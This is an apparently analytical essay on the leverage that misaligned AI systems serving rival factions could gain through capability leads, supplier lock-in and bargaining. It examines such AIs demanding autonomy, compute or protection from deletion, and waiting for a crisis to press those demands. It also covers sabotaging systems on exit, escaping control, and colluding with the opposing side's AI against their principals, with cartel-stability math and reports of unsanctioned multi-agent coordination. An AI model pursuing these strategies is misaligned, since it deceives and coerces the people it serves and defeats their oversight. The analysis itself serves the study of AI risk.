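An AI's lead often covers only some kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of an OpenAI model that ranked first overall when it came out. The model set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. A faction that chose by overall score would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

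Suppose X's 10 per cent lead applies only to cyber operations, and these make up a fifth of each faction's strength. X then adds 2 per cent to a faction's total strength, and the most it can collect falls to about 5 if r is 5 and about 10 if r is 10. A faction could also hire X for cyber operations alone and give the rest of the work to Y, so X would see less of the faction's data and have less authority over its forces.

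A cyber lead is worth more if it also weakens the enemy's other forces. An AI that can shut down the enemy's communications makes their tanks and aircraft less useful. But a weaker AI is good enough for some cyber operations. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. It lags behind closed models, but Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. A faction whose target runs unpatched software would gain little by paying for a better AI.

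### How close the leading systems are

At the end of 2026, the ranking of the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google depends on the date and the test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had tied at 166, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of 206 tasks in eleven fields, but judged it bad at software engineering.

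None of these scores measures a faction's strength, so an 8-point lead on the index could matter a lot or very little in a war. Small gaps may not be real. Epoch's score for Fable 5.1 was 164 in Lee's analysis and 166 in the October newsletter, a difference as large as the gap Lee found between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. When Epoch reviewed eight of the benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

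The tests are also weakest on the kind of work wars require. Commanders and planners make judgements whose results may not be clear for months, whereas AI has improved fastest on tasks a computer can check. In new tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

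Uncertainty about which AI is better reduces what the better one can demand. Suppose r is 5 and both factions think there is a 75 per cent chance that X has the 10 per cent lead and a 25 per cent chance that Y has it. X can then get only about 12, half of what it could get if they were sure X had the lead. Before the contest, an AI's leverage depends on the lead the factions believe it has. An AI with no lead could get as much as one with a real lead if it convinced both factions that it had one, and they might find out the truth only after giving it what it asked for.

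The best open-weight models matter here because they come close to being the second-best AI in the example, and anyone can use them for the cost of running them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by how long they took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Barry's figure for cyber operations, six to seven months, is about twice Kimi's lag. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of benchmarks to measure the gap over several years, since each benchmark reflects when it was made.

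Comparisons of public models may miss the largest gap. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than those they have released. A mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. If a developer gave one faction access to such a model and the other had only public ones, the edge could be far more than 10 per cent. If each faction had a different company's internal model, the edge might be small, but neither would have public test results to compare them.

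Mills also reports a debate over whether companies should permanently keep future frontier models internal, because researchers have struggled to control them in internal tests. This could prevent some accidents, but it would also leave most outsiders with a weaker alternative. That would increase the leverage of whoever controls the internal models, or of the models themselves if they escape control.

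### What a lead of three months means

A lag in months doesn't show how large the capability gap is, because that depends on how fast the leader is improving. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

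Suppose that a three-month lead used to give a faction 10 per cent more strength. If the pace of progress doubles, three months bring as much progress as six did before, and the advantage grows to 21 per cent (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). With r at 5, the most the leader can collect rises from 23 to 44, even though its rival is still only three months behind. If the capability gap instead stays at 10 per cent while the pace doubles, the lag shrinks to about six weeks and the leader's leverage does not change. Open models could therefore halve their lag without reducing the leading AI's leverage.

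Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration is clear only when the data include internal models. A faction watching public releases could therefore underestimate how quickly the leader's advantage was growing.

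How long a lead has to last depends on the contest. A 93-day lead is long enough for a cyberattack or the last weeks of an election campaign. In a war that lasts for years, the second-best AI will catch up with the model that made the original demand, but by then the leader may have a better model. A rival that always stays 93 days behind never removes the leader's leverage. A faction that can wait gains more when a different AI takes the lead, as happened several times in the autumn of 2026.

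The lead could also reinforce itself. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the overall pace probably requires AI to make researchers' work about ten times faster, and argues that each improvement could speed up the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI may soon automate AI research fully, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress after that.

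Secrecy helps a leader stay ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Rivals with equally good internal models might get the same research boost without that information. The leading companies would then stay close to one another, while the open-weight models that a faction could run itself would fall further behind them.

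## Factions tied to a single AI supplier

A rival AI system of equal capability does little to reduce an AI's leverage over a faction that can't switch to it. Suppose faction A has built its forces around system X, and faction B around system Y. If X asks for more autonomy, Y is no help to A if installing it would take a year, or if B's government forbids Y's developer to supply it.

Lock-in is a faction's inability to change its AI supplier quickly or cheaply. If both factions are completely locked in, each is in a bilateral monopoly with its supplier: one buyer and one seller, neither with another partner. A's supplier, X, can't threaten to take its help to B, as a sole supplier could. But X can still refuse to help A while B's supplier, Y, goes on helping B.

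### How open competition ends in dependence

The economist Oliver Williamson developed a theory of how a buyer with many possible suppliers comes to depend on one, a change he called the fundamental transformation. He looked back on the theory in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). In an article by UBS, the economist Oliver Hart explains the change with a coal mine. At first, any of many power companies could build a plant next to the mine. Once one of them has built there, the others are no longer candidates, and if the plant stopped using the mine, it would have to ship coal in, which would be very expensive. Hart adds that Williamson expected bargaining to be especially costly at that point.

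An army choosing an AI could go through the same change. When it signs the contract, X and Y are competing and neither can demand much. A year later the army has reorganised its planning around X, and X can demand any terms the army would still prefer to switching. Economists call this hold-up. One party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other uses that to demand better terms.

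Commercial buyers can recover some of the loss in advance. If X's developer expects to get 20 out of A later, it can offer a discount of up to 20 to win the contract, and competition from Y's developer will push the discount towards 20. This doesn't work well with a misaligned AI, because the discount saves A money, whereas the AI later demands autonomy or protection, and A's contract with the developer doesn't bind the AI.

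Bidding for a contract doesn't always prevent monopoly problems in ordinary commerce. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) discusses a hypothetical private company with a 30-year contract to run a water system. The company has a reason to neglect the pipes near the end of the contract if renewal is in doubt, and it can let the service get worse if renewal is certain. An AI that expects to be replaced would likewise have little reason to leave behind clear records or software that another system could maintain.

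Fear of hold-up, where a supplier demands more once a buyer depends on it, usually makes buyers invest too little, but underinvestment can leave two rivals better off. Suppose two factions each start with 50, and each can spend 25 to build its forces around an AI. The AI's help is worth 40 to a faction whatever its rival does, so if the help is free, both build. Their gains cancel out, and each ends up with 25. If each expects its AI to demand another 20 afterwards, building means spending 45 to gain 40, so neither builds and both keep 50. This happens only if the factions foresee the demand, and if building costs less than 20 they will build anyway.

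### What makes switching slow

Switching would be much harder for an army than for OpenRouter's customers. To replace X, the army would have to connect the new system to its weapons and sensors, test every connection and move its data. It might need to train the new model on its own records, and its officers would have to unlearn habits they had formed for working with X. A misaligned X that wrote much of the army's software could also have made that software hard for other systems to maintain.

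X also holds information about A's plans. If X runs on its developer's servers, A can't be sure of erasing that information, and dismissing X might seem more dangerous than keeping it.

Security rules reduce the number of possible replacements. The US defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI that cover risks such as poisoned training data and stolen systems. In its briefing *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects the standards to reach deep into the supply chain and to favour companies that design their products around them early. Such standards can keep out dangerous systems, but they may also prevent an army from using a capable AI in an emergency because nobody has cleared it.

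A faction may not know everywhere it relies on a model. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products and other companies' services that use its models, according to Reuters' *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes those third-party uses as a major challenge to track.

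Congress had already given the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* lets the Secretary waive the ban for "mission critical functions", where lock-in would probably be worst. The deadline is weak evidence that a military can switch suppliers quickly, because the Navy and other agencies had already banned DeepSeek from their devices, and removing a model that few people use is much easier than replacing one that plans operations.

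### Separate suppliers for rival blocs

When the factions are rival states, the law may also keep each from using the other's AI. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. Under the thresholds given in 荣's magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a model would be restricted if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or it ranked among the world's ten most capable. The draft would also prohibit exports of the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

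The export controls have large exemptions. Under the commerce ministry's explanation in 谢 and 黄 (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, installing a restricted model on machines abroad counts as an export, but giving foreigners access to it through an app, a website or a programming interface does not. Open-source releases would get licences automatically, and the controls would not cover anything already public.

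Online access is of limited use to a country at war with China. The model would run on its developer's machines, so the developer could read the queries and Beijing could order it to stop answering them. The exemption for open models matters more. By 荣's account, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the world's top ten but escapes any real restriction because anyone can already download its weights. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max escape for the same reason, although both exceed the size limit. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, is restricted. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A faction with enough computing power could therefore keep using a published Chinese model whatever Beijing did later.

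The faction might not get the next model. AsiaOne also carries a July report that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

The American restrictions on Chinese models apply mainly to government use. Homeland Security warned that DeepSeek could pass sensitive data to China and that its models might contain malware, which would be a concern even if an agency ran them on its own machines. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and described it as covering Chinese companies' AI in general, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), but Reuters describes only a ban on DeepSeek. The Pentagon's mandatory ban is also narrow, covering DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and related firms. For other Chinese developers, the law only requires the Secretary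 to consider issuing guidance.

Washington has also held back for diplomatic reasons. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had delayed the step to avoid friction with Beijing.

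Even if the American and Chinese blocs stopped using each other's AI entirely, each would still have several suppliers. The United States has Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and China has DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. The law can stop an American army from using a Chinese AI, but the army will face a single supplier only if it also can't switch between American AIs in time. Two parties fighting an election in the same country usually face no such legal barrier.

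### What each pair bargains over

In the running example, A's position falls from 50 to 10 if X withdraws while Y stays with B, so A and X are bargaining over 40, as are B and Y. If each faction and its AI are equally strong bargainers, and the AI loses nothing by leaving, they split the 40 evenly and each AI gets 20.

The result changes if X can make A a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because A will then pay up to 40. If Y can do the same to B, the two AIs collect 80 in total, as much as a sole supplier would.

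| Supply of AI help | Each faction pays | AIs receive in total | Left to each faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI helps both and sets the terms | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Separate AIs, final offers | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Separate AIs, equal bargaining strength | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Free choice between equal AIs | 0 | 0 | 50 |

More generally, if each AI gets a share β of what is at stake in its pair, the two together collect β(2p − 1)V, while a sole supplier would collect the full (2p − 1)V. A sole supplier depends less on bargaining skill than X does, because it can let A and B bid against each other for exclusive help, while X has only one bidder.

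The calculation also covers partial lock-in. If A would lose 12 by moving to an equally good AI that asked for nothing, X could demand at most 12, and an equal split would give X 6. The figure of 10 for an abandoned A assumes that X leaves without doing harm. If X could damage A's systems as it left and cut A's position to 5, the amount at stake would be 45.

This analysis assumes that each pair takes the other pair's deal as given. Economists now call this approach Nash-in-Nash, and it goes back to *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988). Each pair divides its gains by the rule John Nash proposed for two bargainers, assuming that every other pair will agree. *“Nash-in-Nash” Bargaining* (Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee, 2014) shows that if firms take turns making offers in quick succession, and certain conditions on what each firm contributes hold,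 there is an equilibrium in which all the firms agree at prices very close to the Nash-in-Nash ones.

The assumption is awkward in many markets because one firm takes part in several negotiations and must act as if its negotiators never spoke to each other. It is more natural for two factions with separate AIs, but the result still depends on it. If A expected Y to abandon B as soon as X left, A would expect to end up with 50 whether X stayed or left, so X's threat to leave would give it no leverage. If only the price B pays Y changed, A would be unaffected, because B would have the same help.

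When the parties take turns making offers, patience also matters. If each round of delay shrinks a deal's value by three times as large a percentage for A as for X, and the rounds are short, X gets three quarters of the 40, so A gives up 30. A faction under attack is likely to be in a hurry, as is an early schemer that expects its developer to replace it soon.

### When the AI depends on its faction

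An AI needs chips and electricity, and in a war it needs somebody to protect the building that houses them. If A provides all this, X loses something by leaving. Write g for the value to X of what it would lose, in the same units as A's payment t. A gains 40 − t from a deal and X gains t + g, so an equal split gives

t = (40 − g) / 2.

If g is 20, A gives X 10. If g is 40, A gives nothing, and above that X would make concessions to A to stay. These figures assume that A can bargain. If X can make a final offer and A believes it is final, A will still give up to 40, however much X would lose if A refused. But A will find that threat harder to believe if carrying it out would destroy X.

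X may also depend on A winning. Suppose that if B won, it would destroy X's servers, and X could not run anywhere else. Without X's help, A's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so by leaving, X loses 40 per cent of the value it places on survival. If X values survival at 100, as much as A values the prize, then g is 40 and an equal bargain gives X nothing.

X depends less on the state when copies of the model run elsewhere, at least if X cares more about the model surviving than about any one copy. A developer with many other customers would lose only some revenue if the state stopped using its model. A state can therefore have strong leverage over the AI in its data centre but little over the company that built it.

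Export controls can make an AI more dependent on its home country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The US export control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule would also make it harder for a Chinese AI or its developer to find good hardware outside China.

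The form of payment affects later bargains. Suppose g is 20 and A pays the 10 by giving X servers that X controls. If X now needs A less and g falls to 10, the next payment rises to 15. A donation to a cause that X favours would not have this effect. A faction should therefore be more reluctant to pay in computing power or autonomy than the size of the immediate payment suggests.

### Demands in a short crisis

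A faction is more locked in to its AI supplier when the contest is short. Suppose A needs three months to replace X and would lose 40 by going without AI for a whole war, with the loss building up evenly. In a year-long war, A goes without AI for a quarter of the time and loses 10, so an equal split gives X 5. In a war of three months or less, A would lose the full 40, so X gets 20. Real losses don't build up evenly, and an early defeat can decide a long war, so A can't rely on having time to recover.

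In peacetime, A would have time to replace X, or could keep a second supplier ready. A misaligned AI therefore has a reason to demand nothing until a crisis begins, and A could learn little from years of undemanding service about what it will demand then. An AI that also advises A on diplomacy has a worse conflict of interest, because a sudden confrontation would increase its own leverage. It would also leave B no time to replace Y, so both AIs would have the most leverage at the same time.

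## Conditions for an alliance between AIs on opposing sides

In a crisis, the AI systems on both sides can have leverage over their factions at the same time. They might gain more by forming an alliance, which is an open or tacit agreement on what to demand of both factions. If system X, which helps faction A, and system Y, which helps faction B, can keep such an agreement, the factions in effect face a sole supplier again and no longer benefit from having a second AI in the market.

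The argument that rival AIs would ally depends on five claims: both AIs gain from agreeing, they can communicate or at least predict each other, each can trust the other's promises, they can divide the gains, and neither faction can offer either one a better deal. Trust is probably the hardest condition to meet for two AIs on opposite sides of a war.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that people can readily prevent collusion among advanced AIs. He proposes putting questions to several AIs and having others criticise the answers, even if nobody trusts any of them individually. In his view, collusion gets harder as the AIs become more numerous and as their knowledge, situations and roles diverge. It is also harder if each AI makes a single decision instead of a long series, if the AIs can't see most of what the others do, and if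 one defector is enough to ruin the scheme. A panel of rival critics has most of these features. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) adds restricted communication to the list.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, disagrees. *On heterogeneous objectives* (Christiano, 2015) quotes his advice that people who can't reach a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine they can do it with two or more. Yudkowsky replied to Drexler that if twenty AIs far cleverer than humans would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to expect incentives arranged by humans to make them betray one another. The AIs would look for a way around the arrangement, and would be better at finding one than humans would be at blocking it.

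Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree less than it seems. Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AIs would not collude, and that sceptics have never shown that every arrangement would. Yudkowsky grants that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could do enough to protect anyone from the stronger ones that follow. Drexler thinks they could, by helping people build defences before stronger AIs arrive.

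Drexler also assumes a single owner who chooses how many AIs to use, what each one does and which of them can talk. Rival factions can't do this, because each controls only its own AI. War does meet some of his conditions for preventing collusion. X and Y have opposing tasks, much of their work is secret, and if a faction can switch freely, one defector is enough to break the alliance. An alliance is easier, though, because there are only two of them, they make decisions repeatedly, and they probably learned from much the same text. Recent evidence is mixed. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that instances of one developer's model have coordinated without permission, while Claude agents with conflicting goals tried to shut each other down.

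### What both AIs could gain

AIs with opposing tasks can have compatible aims. X's job is to defeat B, but a misaligned X may not care who wins. If X wants servers from A and Y wants servers from B, each can get more without the other getting less.

Two power-seeking AIs can cooperate now even if competition for the same resources would eventually make them enemies, which is a common objection to the idea of such an alliance. Suppose X assigns a value of 1 to controlling everything and 0 to either being shut down or seeing Y in control. An even chance of beating Y later is then worth 0.5 to X, which is better than both AIs being shut down today. X would refuse only if it disliked Y's victory as much as it valued its own, which would put Y's victory at −1 and the gamble at 0. Yudkowsky thinks developers have far too little control over an AI's aims to produce a pair so exactly opposed.

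AIs that do what their factions want have no reason to ally. If X only wants A to win, it has no demands of its own to coordinate with Y.

Christiano illustrates how two AIs could escape a conflict that humans designed for them. Each day, each AI can steal a cookie worth 1 to it. If the other AI intervenes, the thief loses 2 and the other gains 1. If they meet every day, each can let the other steal for as long as the other returns the favour, even though each seems to do best by stopping the other. If they meet only once, they could still both steal by committing in advance, or by reasoning about each other's reasoning.

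Christiano nevertheless doubts that collusion is inevitable, mainly because of how developers train AIs. Standard methods adjust a model to do better on the inputs it receives, and don't reward it for sacrificing its score now to influence what comes later. Such a model would stop the theft in front of it even if that left it worse off later. This is somewhat reassuring about an AI that answers isolated questions, but an AI that bargains with an army over its future autonomy has long-term goals. Christiano concedes that people shouldn't count on AIs with conflicting long-term goals to do anything except pursue some combination of those goals.

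### Bargaining faster than humans can

Even if an AI would gain from a deal with the AI on the opposing side, it might also gain from a deal with people. One reason to expect it to choose the other AI is that AIs could bargain with each other faster and more precisely than with humans.

By analogy, suppose two industrial nations want to colonise a pre-industrial tribe's land. The nations hate each other much more than they dislike the tribe, so the tribe tries to play them off against each other. In return for protection, it offers to show one nation where the resources are and to lead the other into a trap. But the nations' envoys meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and they understand each other's hints. One side mentions the tribe's offer to score a point in another negotiation. The other becomes suspicious and makes a better offer of its own. Because the tribe isn't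 there when they settle the terms, the nations end up exploiting it together, even though they like each other no more than before.

Critics reply that real colonial powers spent much of their time fighting one another, and that local peoples took sides in those wars with very different results. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, perhaps partly because of their choice of allies. Defenders of the analogy answer that colonised peoples rarely gained by playing both sides, and that the European powers divided up Africa more or less peacefully. The history shows that bitter rivals can agree at a third party's expense, but it gives little reason to think they usually will.

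The analogy also depends on the two powerful parties being the best able to communicate with each other, which could easily be false in a war. If X exchanges messages with A's officers all day, while Y runs on an enemy network that A is trying to cut off, X would be better placed to bargain with A than with Y. The argument is stronger for an election, where both sides might use AIs connected to the public internet.

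AIs that can't talk to each other might still predict each other. Some people argue that better reasoners converge on the same methods, so two extremely capable AIs could each work out what the other would decide and keep to a deal that neither had proposed. Humans would be left out because neither AI could predict them as well as it could predict the other AI. This is speculative even for AIs far more capable than today's. Current models only sometimes treat a similar player's choice as linked to their own, and X and Y would have to arrive separately at the same terms, because if X holds out for 40 and Y guesses 25, the factions will go to Y.

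### Why a cartel might hold

Companies that fix prices have similar trouble trusting each other, because they can't ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out when collusion can last. Collusion is tacit when sellers keep prices high without discussing it, because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them.

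Suppose the factions buy help anew each round and can switch freely between X and Y, and the running example's figures apply every round. X and Y each ask for 40 and serve a different faction, so together they collect 80 per round. X could undercut Y slightly and collect almost 80 in one round, but the competition that followed would leave X with nothing in later rounds.

Write δ for the value X puts on income in the next round compared with the same income now. X stays in the alliance if

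40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … ≥ 80.

The left side adds up to 40 / (1 − δ), so the condition is δ ≥ 1/2, meaning the alliance lasts only if each AI values the next round at least half as much as the present one. A company would easily meet this condition if a round lasted a month, because money a month from now is worth nearly as much as money today.

The contest may not last until the next round, however. If it ends with probability ρ after each round, X has only a 1 − ρ chance of collecting again, and the condition becomes

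δ ≥ 1 / (2(1 − ρ)).

If the chance of ending is 20 per cent, δ must be at least 0.625. If the chance is above 50 per cent, δ would have to be greater than 1, so even an AI that cared about the future as much as the present would cheat.

The same formula applies if X expects its developer to replace it. A scheming AI with more than an even chance of being replaced before the next round has no reason to keep its agreement with Y, unless its successor will share its aims. Ivaldi and colleagues argue that collusion between companies is likewise harder in innovative markets, because a firm that may soon lose its market position has less to fear from retaliation.

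Ivaldi and colleagues also derive the minimum value of δ for other circumstances:

| Circumstance | Minimum δ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, no known end | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| n sellers | 1 − 1/n | 0.80 with five |
| Market ends with probability ρ each round | 1 / (2(1 − ρ)) | 0.71 if ρ is 0.3 |
| A competing newcomer appears with probability μ each round | 1 / (2 − μ) | 0.67 if μ is 0.5 |
| Sellers can change prices only every T rounds | (1/2)^(1/T) | 0.84 if T is 4 |

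The figures for more sellers support Drexler's point about numbers. Twenty AIs would need a δ of at least 0.95. The newcomer could be an open-weight model that a faction runs on its own machines, if it is good enough to replace X or Y.

### The final round

A known end date is worse for the alliance than an uncertain one. Suppose the contest is an election, and X and Y know which round of bargaining is the last. Neither has anything to lose by undercutting the other in that round, so both will. Because they expect this, they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they undercut each other then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the alliance never starts. This argument applies better to elections than to wars, which seldom have a fixed end date.

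The alliance also depends on the length of a round, which is how long X could profit from cheating before Y responded. If a war has a 75 per cent chance of ending within a year and Y can respond within a month, the chance that the war ends first is only about 11 per cent, and the alliance needs a δ of just 0.56. But if the factions sign year-long contracts, X can win both factions' contracts for the whole year, and the war will probably end before Y can retaliate, so no amount of patience could sustain the alliance.

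Collusion would be easier for AIs that renegotiate every hour, and harder if factions buy help rarely and in large amounts. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to make collusion harder. But a long contract would not stop a misaligned AI from making new demands. It would also increase lock-in, so a faction that breaks up an alliance this way may become more dependent on one supplier.

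Secrecy protects the factions too. If A does well in battle, Y can't tell whether X has broken a promise to hold back or A has been lucky. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a market in which a seller that loses its customers can't tell whether a rival undercut it or demand collapsed. The sellers then have to start a price war after every collapse, even if nobody cheated, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. If bad luck looks like cheating in 30 per cent of rounds, δ must be at least 0.71, and above 50 per cent no such alliance can last.

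These results show when an alliance could survive, but not whether X and Y would form one. Ivaldi and colleagues say economic theory has little to offer on that question.

### Promises that need no future

Several proposals would let AIs trust each other even in a final round. The simplest is a verifiable commitment, such as a program X can't alter that automatically carries out its side of the bargain. This could work for a payment, but it is harder to apply to help in a war, because no simple program can judge whether X is holding back. And as long as A's engineers can retrain X, they can undo a promise it made in good faith.

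Another proposal is mutual inspection, in which each AI examines the other to see what it intends to do. X would have to give Y a copy of its weights, which Y could then run for B. Y would also need to know that A's machines were running the version it had examined. Even with the right weights, Y would have to read X's intentions from a vast set of numbers, which people can't yet do reliably. A much more capable AI might manage it, so the proposal is more plausible for the superhuman systems that Yudkowsky has in mind than for the first AIs to advise an army.

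Most ambitiously, X and Y could build a successor that combines their aims and hand it everything they control. Once the successor was in charge, neither could betray the other. But they would first have to identify their own aims well enough to copy them, agree on how much weight to give each set, and stop each other from sabotaging the work. They would also need machines that neither faction could switch off. An alliance with all of this would have little need to bargain with the factions.

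The AIs could also do without binding promises if each kept enough power to hurt the other after the contest, as two armies do when they stay armed after a truce. For X and Y, this might mean each controlling its own data centres, so the alliance would depend on the factions having already conceded that control.

### Dividing the proceeds

If X and Y are equally capable, the obvious split is an even one. Each can collect 40 from its own faction, so neither has to compensate the other. Their different goals may even help, since X can ask A for computing time while Y asks B never to delete its weights.

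A capability edge makes an even split harder to sustain. Suppose X has the 10 per cent lead from the earlier example, which let it collect about 23 in open competition, and the alliance still collects 80. X then loses 17 a round if the alliance collapses, instead of 40, so it needs a δ of at least 0.71 to stay. If X gets 47 and Y gets 33, both need a δ of only about 0.59. That is still above one half, because giving X enough to stay makes Y more tempted to cheat. If X's lead lets it collect 44 in open competition, X does better with no alliance than with an even split.

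An alliance is also harder to form and keep when the lead is likely to change. An AI that expects to overtake its partner next month has reason to delay an agreement or demand a larger share, and its partner has reason to cheat before being overtaken.

### Stopping work on one side or both

An alliance needs a threat to back its demands. The most obvious threat is a general withdrawal, in which X and Y refuse to help either faction. This threat is worthless in a purely positional contest, because it returns both factions to 50. If each has been giving up 40 for AI help, the withdrawal leaves each 40 better off. They would gain even more in a war that AI help makes more destructive. A general withdrawal can hurt the factions only if they have come to need AI for something besides beating each other.

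The alliance must therefore threaten selective withdrawal, in which one faction loses its AI while its rival keeps its own. If only X withdraws, A again stands to lose 40 and will pay up to that much to prevent it. If factions can switch suppliers, the alliance must also stop Y from offering to replace X. If they can't switch, Y can't replace X, and X could make the threat alone.

In the locked-in case, an alliance provides a way to pay for the strike. X earns nothing from A while it is idle. But Y can tell B that B's position will be worth 90 if B pays, and that otherwise Y will stop working and X will go back to work for A, leaving B with 10. B will pay up to 80. If Y passes half of this to X, X earns as much from refusing to work as it would have earned from A. The two AIs are then making the same offer as a sole supplier that helps only one side.

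But X runs on A's machines. If B would destroy them after winning and X values survival at 100, X loses 40 by striking, as in the earlier example. X then needs another 40 in compensation, which takes all of B's payment. Y would collect nothing and gain only a better chance of its own survival.

Y could offer something easier to provide, such as a promise to run a copy of X on B's machines after the war. But by then X would have no way to punish Y for breaking the promise, so the final-round problem returns when X has the most to lose. A might also replace or retrain X as soon as X stopped work.

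If A gives in at once, X never has to strike and needs no compensation. But A has reason to give in only if it believes that X would strike, so if the alliance can't compensate X for striking, A can ignore the threat.

### Better offers from humans

The factions can try to pay one of the AIs to leave the alliance. A can't do this alone, because X already earns 40 a round from the alliance and X's ordinary help is worth only 40 to A. Together, though, A and B could offer X 45 a round to serve them both, and each faction would keep 27.5 instead of 10. But Y would then have no customers and would offer its help for less, which would tempt the factions to drop X. X should accept only if it trusts them to keep using it.

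Humans may have an advantage over a rival AI in bargaining with an AI, because they can make offers openly and back them with courts and contracts that they have reasons to uphold. Two AIs conspiring against their owners have no court to enforce their agreement, and each knows that the other is willing to deceive the people it works for. Revolutionaries often turn on each other after winning for similar reasons. Only a few people need to make the offer, and an AI with modest wants might accept a small share of what they control. An AI that wants as many resources as possible is much harder to satisfy.

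In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein gives reasons to doubt that humans and AIs could keep such bargains. The paper applies a standard theory of war, in which fighting destroys resources, so some peaceful division is always better for both sides. They still fight if they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs, because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do, and an AI that is rapidly growing stronger will want better terms later. The two sides also lack the similarities that help human enemies agree on limits, such as each having cities that the other can promise to spare.

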